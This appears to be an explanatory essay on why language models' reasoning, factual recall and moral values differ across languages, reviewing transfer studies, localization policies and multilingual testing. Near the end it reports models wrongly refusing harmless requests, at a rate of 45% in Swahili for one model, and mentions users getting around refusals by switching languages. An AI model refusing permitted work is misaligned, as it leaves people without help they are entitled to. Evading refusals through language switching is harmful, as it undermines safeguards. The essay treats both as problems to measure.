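Many reasoning problems also require factual knowledge. Answering whether a crocodile could outrun a pigeon requires knowing something about both animals, whereas "22 plus 23" includes all the facts needed. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) separated reasoning from factual knowledge in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*. They fine-tuned four models, all since superseded, mostly on English questions and tested them in nine other languages.

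Some questions required general knowledge, and the researchers could supply none, some or all of the relevant facts. Other questions required no knowledge at all. These covered arithmetic, rearranging lists of words and drawing logical conclusions about invented names. The researchers measured transfer with this ratio:

T = (s − g) / (1 − g)

Here s is the share of questions answered correctly in English that the model also answers correctly in the other language, and g is the accuracy of random guessing. With four options, g is 0.25. If a model gets 80 questions right in English and 74 of the same questions right in Chinese, s is 0.925 and T is 0.9.

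Transfer improved on the general-knowledge questions as the researchers supplied more facts. The transfer ratio often exceeded 90% in seven of the nine languages on questions that required no knowledge. Llama 2 did much worse in Arabic and Hebrew, but versions with extra training in Hebrew exceeded 95%. Llama 2's weak Hebrew seems to have been the obstacle in that language, since the reasoning transferred once its Hebrew improved.

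Hidden states and active neurons also overlapped more between languages on the knowledge-free questions, especially in the middle layers. Hu and colleagues suggest that models share the neurons they use for reasoning but store facts separately for each language. However, the arithmetic questions contain the same digits in every language, and this alone would increase the overlap. All the questions also had lettered options, which are the kind of shared output that helped transfer in the Othello models.

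Newer tests also find that models have difficulty transferring facts between languages, but they cast doubt on the idea that models store facts separately for each language. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, asked five reasoning models about local facts from around the world. After adjusting for each model's reading ability in the language of the question, they found that a model was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to be right if that language used the same script as the language in which the fact is mainly recorded. Once they accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages were related or even the same.

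Names may be part of the problem, because the name of a Serbian monastery looks different in Latin letters. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with the name in its original script, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on others. The 2.1-point gain is a small part of a 12-point gap, so most of the gap needs another explanation.

Models can often recall a fact after switching languages. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), reasoning in the language of the question raised scores on two recall tests by 7 and 6 points. With the same amount of computation, the gains were 16 and 15 points when the model could consider where the fact came from and switch to a suitable language. The model already contained the facts, so the results fit uneven access to shared knowledge better than complete separation between languages.

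Moral judgments can also depend on recall. A model may need to recall what a community expects of an eldest son before it can judge his conduct. If models learn such rules the way they learn facts, rules found mostly in one language should not transfer to others, while rules found in every language should appear shared.

### Language as a clue to opinion

The remaining explanation is hypothetical. A model's values might differ even between languages it knows well because the opinions in pretraining text vary by language, while the answers to arithmetic problems do not.

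The opinions in a language's text depend on who writes it. Suppose 80% of one group of writers and 30% of another approve of moving abroad for work. If the first group writes 70% of the English text on the subject and the second writes the rest, 65% of that text is favourable (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the first group writes only 20% of the text in another language, 40% of it is favourable. A model that predicts both languages well must give favourable answers more often in English, even if it represents work and family identically in each. In contrast, the language doesn't help predict the sum of 36 and 59, because both groups agree that it is 95.

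In this example, the language adds no information if the prompt already identifies the writer's group. If the hypothesis is right, stating who is asking should therefore shrink the difference between languages. After post-training, however, the model might ignore the clue about the writer or use it to tailor its advice.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested the effect of language separately from the effect of naming a country. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten dilemmas, including arranged marriage and whether to defy a manager. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (favours the group) to 5 (favours the individual). Using the local language without naming a country shifted all three models' advice towards the group compared with English, and naming the country in English shifted it further.

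When both versions named the country, switching from English to the local language changed scores little. Claude's score fell by 0.14 points, Gemini's rose by 0.14, and GPT-5.4's rose by 0.09, which was not significant. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. But the comparisons with unlabelled English used only ten replies per model, and the two scoring models agreed only moderately.

Several other results bear on the hypothesis:

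- In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Chinese prompts and instructions to answer as a Chinese person each made models' survey answers more like those of Chinese participants.
- *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) placed the answers of a system called JEV on a scale from its imitation of Americans (0) to its imitation of Saudis (1). Without a persona, it scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, so the language had almost no effect.
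- *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that models can work out a user's background from clues, such as the name of a French shop, without adapting the answer to it.

The link between training text and answers is clearest in politics. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports that models favour governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 about the politics of 38 countries in English and in each country's main language. After they gave an open model extra pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive.

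That experiment shows that opinions in the training text can change a model's answers. It leaves open whether the model infers anything about the person asking, because storing separate opinions for each language would produce the same pattern across countries.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found evidence against the idea that models store opinions separately for each language. They used DPO to train copies of two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos, some to favour left-wing answers and others to favour right-wing ones, with 20,000 examples in each set. They then asked the models for opinions on 239 policy statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference was on one issue in one right-wing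 copy.

Opinions therefore transferred much better than the invented facts that Gaber and colleagues used. But all five languages use the Latin script and have plenty of training text, and Bandarkar and colleagues found that even facts transferred with little difficulty between languages that share a script. The result for opinions may not hold for Arabic or Hindi.

Evidence on broader moral values supports the hypothesis less. Native speakers' moral concerns mostly did not predict models' choices in their language, and models' support for China's official values was not highest in Chinese. Language may work as a clue mainly where the training text consistently favours one side, as it does on some political and religious subjects.

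### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Values | Reasoning | What should reduce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training changes the output of one language | A new value appears in lettered answers more than in prose | Gains appear in numerical answers more than in written steps | A common answer format |
| The model misreads the question | Answers move towards chance in weak languages | Accuracy falls in the same languages | Inserting hidden states from a successful run |
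| Facts transfer poorly | Local rules stay in their language, while common rules spread | Only problems that require recall suffer | Stating the rule or fact in the prompt |
| Language is a clue to opinion | Answers follow the opinions in each language's text, even in strong languages | Sums do not change | Stating who is asking |

Existing experiments don't show which of these explanations is right, because they either test values and reasoning separately or don't target either in training. Weeber and colleagues trained opinions with DPO in English and tested them in five similar languages. Hu and colleagues trained reasoning by fine-tuning on mostly English examples and tested it in ten less similar languages. Seawell and colleagues compared values and reasoning in one model, but their training data didn't target a particular value or skill.

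### A matched experiment

A fairer comparison would use the same stories to test both values and reasoning. In each story, someone would have to choose between a job abroad and staying near ageing parents, and the text would give the wages, rent and travel costs. The value question would ask what the person should do, and the reasoning question would ask which choice would leave more money after a year. Each question would have two lettered options in random order. Native speakers would write the stories in English, Spanish, Arabic and Swahili.

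Researchers would start from one model and train separate copies on the value question and the reasoning question. Every copy would get the same number of examples, in the same language, with the same form of reinforcement learning. Researchers would reward one value copy for choosing to stay and another for choosing to leave. They could use a pilot to set the difficulty of the sums so that equal training produces equal gains in English. All copies would also have to reason in the language of the question, because switching to English could be mistaken for transfer.

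The useful measure is the gain from English training divided by the gain from training in the test language. The figures below are invented.

| Arabic test | Gain from English training | Gain from Arabic training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 24 points | 30 points | 0.8 |
| Choosing to stay | 21 points | 30 points | 0.7 |
| Choosing to leave | 9 points | 30 points | 0.3 |

If the model misread Arabic, all three ratios should fall, and it should also fail basic questions about the story, such as where the job is. If training changed only the English output, the ratios should fall further when the model answers in prose.

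The pattern in the table would suggest that the model uses the language of a question as a clue about the person asking. If Arabic text favours staying near one's parents more than English text does, English training towards staying should carry over to Arabic more easily than English training towards leaving. Stating that the person asking is Canadian should narrow the difference. The researchers would need to repeat the comparison on a log-odds scale, because a model that already chooses staying 75% of the time in Arabic has less room to move in that direction. They would also need several runs of each copy, since a single run could produce such a difference by chance.

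## Should a model hold the same values in every language?

A model should get arithmetic right in every language, but people disagree about whether its advice on leaving ageing parents for a job abroad should vary with the language. A developer could aim for identical answers for everyone, answers that fit local norms, or fixed core values with some variation in the rest.

### Three aims that can conflict

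Giving the same answers in every language protects people from arbitrary treatment. A bilingual woman in Madrid who asks about divorce should get the same advice in English and Spanish, because her marriage is the same. Consistent answers would also stop people from getting around a refusal by switching languages. But someone has to choose those answers deliberately, or the mostly English training text will largely determine them. OpenAI was wary of a similar role in March 2026, when it explained that it does not train models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society because doing so would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

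Answers that fit local norms may be more useful, because defying a manager or telling one's parents about a same-sex partner carries different risks in different places. Governments also want local versions, according to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) describes a reported plan for a version of ChatGPT adapted to the dialect, culture and law of the United Arab Emirates.

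But a model can warn someone about local risks without sharing the majority's opinion. In a 25-country Pew Research Center survey, 96% of Nigerian adults considered homosexuality morally unacceptable (Evans, Lesage et al., 2026, *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*). A model that adopted this view would condemn gay Nigerians who asked it for help. Opinions also change. The share of Kenyans who disapprove of divorce fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, so a model that had learned its views from older Kenyan text would no longer match Kenyan opinion.

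OpenAI's policy is a version of the fixed core. Its rules against enabling severe harms, such as terrorism and mass surveillance, apply in every country. In its consumer products, localization may change the language or tone of a reply but not the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI's rulebook for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), allows localization to override only the lowest-ranking principles, except where the law requires more. If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

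It is hard to decide what belongs in the core. Few people object to a rule against helping terrorists, but countries disagree about how a model should talk about a gay couple's wedding, and a rule about facts doesn't settle that disagreement. The exception for local law could also become large in a country that restricts speech on such subjects. OpenAI's pilot in Estonia is a much easier case because it adapts ChatGPT to the school curriculum and local teaching methods.

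### One model and the opinions of 92 populations

If models picked up local values along with each language, they would suit each place without extra work from developers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether this happens by comparing a model's moral judgments with those of people in 92 countries and territories. The human answers came from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which ask people to rate actions from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers used the 13 questions that both surveys word identically. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, each question ten times in each survey language and averaged the answers.

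For countries with several languages, they weighted the averages by each language's share of the survey questionnaires. In Nigeria, 55% of the questionnaires were in English, 28% in Hausa, 14% in Yoruba and 3% in Igbo. If the model rated divorce 6 in English, 4 in Hausa and 5 in Yoruba and Igbo, its score for Nigeria would be about 5.3.

They then measured how far apart each pair of countries was, once with the human answers and once with the model's:

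d = √([(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] / n)

Here x₁ and y₁ are the two countries' scores on the first question, and n is the number of questions. Suppose there are two questions, and the countries differ by 4 points on homosexuality but agree on bribery. The distance between them is √(16/2), or about 2.8. If the model's scores for the same countries differ by only 1 point on homosexuality and match on bribery, its distance is about 0.7, a quarter of the real one.

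GPT-4o-mini's answers varied substantially between languages, but the differences did not match those between populations. Its answers were closest to people's in English-speaking and Western European countries. In the model's scores, Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries were closer to the rest of the world than they are in the surveys, while distances between countries within each group were mostly slightly larger. The pattern also varied by subject.

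| Subject | Model's scores compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribery | Harsher almost everywhere, with little variation between countries |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close together, in the range typical of WEIRD countries |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries, and mixed within them |
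| Political violence | Generally more accepting, with more variation between countries |

The paper contradicts itself about the second row. It describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, but also reports that the model's scores are close to those of WEIRD populations, who are more permissive than people elsewhere. The model was therefore probably more permissive than people in most other countries.

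Some of the lost diversity comes from the method. In the study by Vicario and colleagues, language was the model's only clue to the country. Seven of the countries, including Egypt, Lebanon and Morocco, used only Arabic questionnaires, so they all received the same model score. Twelve Spanish-only countries and territories in Latin America shared a single score of their own. Kenya's score weighted the model's English answers at 86% and its Swahili answers at 14%, so it could differ from Britain's by only 14% of the gap between those two sets of answers. But most pairs of countries share no language, so the method is unlikely to explain all of the convergence. The researchers also tested only one wording in each language.

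### One language, many countries

People who share a language can have very different values. The table shows the percentage of adults in Evans and colleagues' survey who consider each thing morally unacceptable.

| Country | Homosexuality | Abortion | Divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 7% | 27% | 7% |
| Argentina | 19% | 53% | 12% |
| Mexico | 24% | 60% | 24% |
| United Kingdom | 16% | 20% | 9% |
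| United States | 39% | 47% | 23% |
| Kenya | 80% | 81% | 30% |
| Nigeria | 96% | 86% | 55% |

A model fitted to the values of "English speakers" would have to match either British or Nigerian values, or an average that fits neither country. Many Kenyans and Nigerians also speak other languages, so a person asking a question in English from Lagos may hold views that English text did little to shape. Even a person's country is only a rough guide to their opinions. In the United States, 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics consider homosexuality morally wrong.

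In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested which country's opinions models associate with a language. They asked six models, all since superseded, to imagine surveying people about a topic, without saying where those people lived. They then compared the imagined answers with the same two values surveys. In English, all six models were closer to American opinion than to opinion across the countries where English is a native language. None leaned towards American opinion in Portuguese, but five did in Dutch, even though Dutch indicates one country much more clearly than English does.

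Models with better language skills did not reliably have a better cultural fit. Among Google's Gemma models, those that scored higher on language tests also matched human opinion better in all four languages tested. Among OpenAI's models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched human opinion less well. How consistently a model answered the same question predicted its fit better than its language skills did, so some of the poor fit was probably noise.

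### What a model loses when its languages become more alike

Developers often try to make a model process a text and its translations more similarly, so that knowledge learned in English becomes available in other languages. This can cause mistakes when the right answer depends on location. For example, "911" is probably the wrong answer for someone who asks in Greek for the emergency number.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured this loss in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They used Global MMLU for academic questions that have the same answer everywhere. To test local knowledge, they used BLEND, a set of questions about particular cultures, and removed the country names so the model had to infer the country from the language. They call a drop in the BLEND score "cultural erasure".

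| Version of the model | Same answer everywhere | Local answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| Steered towards English | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| Trained on translated instructions | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Trained to prefer replies in the question's language | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| Trained to give translations similar hidden states | 61.2% | 45.0% |

Every method raised general accuracy but lowered local accuracy. For the two most effective methods, the loss was larger than the gain. Training also made the models more likely to choose an American or British answer to a question in another language.

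The researchers then tried to recover the local answers by steering. They computed a direction from pairs of questions with and without the country's name and added it at layer 28 of 48, while steering towards English at layer 20. The original model's scores rose to 59.4% and 55.4%. With the same steering, the version trained to prefer replies in the question's language reached 61.0% and 50.9%. It beat the unsteered original on both tests but gave fewer correct local answers than the steered original.

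Han and colleagues conclude that training suppresses most of this knowledge and permanently destroys some of it. The evidence is good for suppression, since steering could not have supplied thousands of local facts, but weaker for permanent loss, because another method might recover more.

The scores for individual languages also suggest that language is a poor guide to a user's country. The original model did worst on local questions in Arabic (38.9%) and Spanish (39.9%), both spoken in many countries. The test accepted only Algerian answers in Arabic and only answers from Spain in Spanish, so a reply that was right for Egypt or Mexico could count as wrong. Steering raised the Korean score by 13 points but the Arabic score by less than 2.

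BLEND tests knowledge of local customs, so these results do not show that the same training makes a model's moral views more uniform. But they give developers a reason to check for side effects when they bring languages closer together in a model to extend refusals to more languages, as Bu and colleagues did.

### What English tests can tell a developer

Developers have to decide which answers should vary between languages before they can interpret the differences they find. Scoring models on whether their answers are identical would penalise one for giving the correct Greek emergency number, while scoring them on agreement with surveys of local opinion would favour one that condemned homosexuality when it answered Nigerians. A developer who wants a core of values to stay fixed needs one set of questions on which answers must not vary and another on which they may.

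For the second set, it helps to vary country and language separately, as Jeripity Venkata did. A model that gives different advice to English speakers in Leeds and Lagos is responding to the place. If its advice to someone in Lagos changes between English and Yoruba, it is responding to the language, which is harder to justify.

The earlier training experiments suggest how far a developer can rely on results in English.

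| Result in English | What it suggests about other languages | What still needs testing in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Training improved reasoning | Some improvement is likely | Accuracy, and the language of the written steps |
| Safety training reduced harmful replies | Some reduction is likely | The remaining rate, mistaken refusals, and whether the model replies in the user's language |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data did not weaken refusals | Very little | Refusals, especially in the language of the new data |
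| The model gives balanced advice on a disputed moral question | Very little | The same question, with and without a named country |

Some developers now publish results for several languages, but the clearest examples concern ability. In February 2026, Anthropic's safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.6 became its first to include tests of the accuracy gap between English and low-resource languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 warns that "output quality varies by language" and lists two multilingual tests, both under capabilities. Such tests cannot show whether a model's refusals or moral advice remain reliable in the same languages. OpenAI's document on localization explains what may vary between countries but does not report measurements of what actually varies.

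Good scores in a few large languages are weak evidence of how a model will do in small ones. French, German and Spanish share a script and have plenty of training text, so a model that does well in two of them will probably do well in the third. Yoruba has much less training text, and its sentences often need more tokens. A developer who can test only ten languages would therefore learn more from a mix of scripts and amounts of training text than from the ten largest languages.

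An average across languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests in each of 43 languages and 45% in another, its average is only 3%. Neuwinger and colleagues found that 45% rate for one model in Swahili. Weighting the average by number of speakers would make failures in languages with few speakers even harder to see, so developers should also report the worst result and name the languages they did not test.

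Each language also needs enough questions. With 200 harmful requests, an estimate of a 2% failure rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the test could easily miss a language with a 4% rate. Native speakers need to check a sample of the replies, because an automatic grader may mistake garbled text for a refusal.
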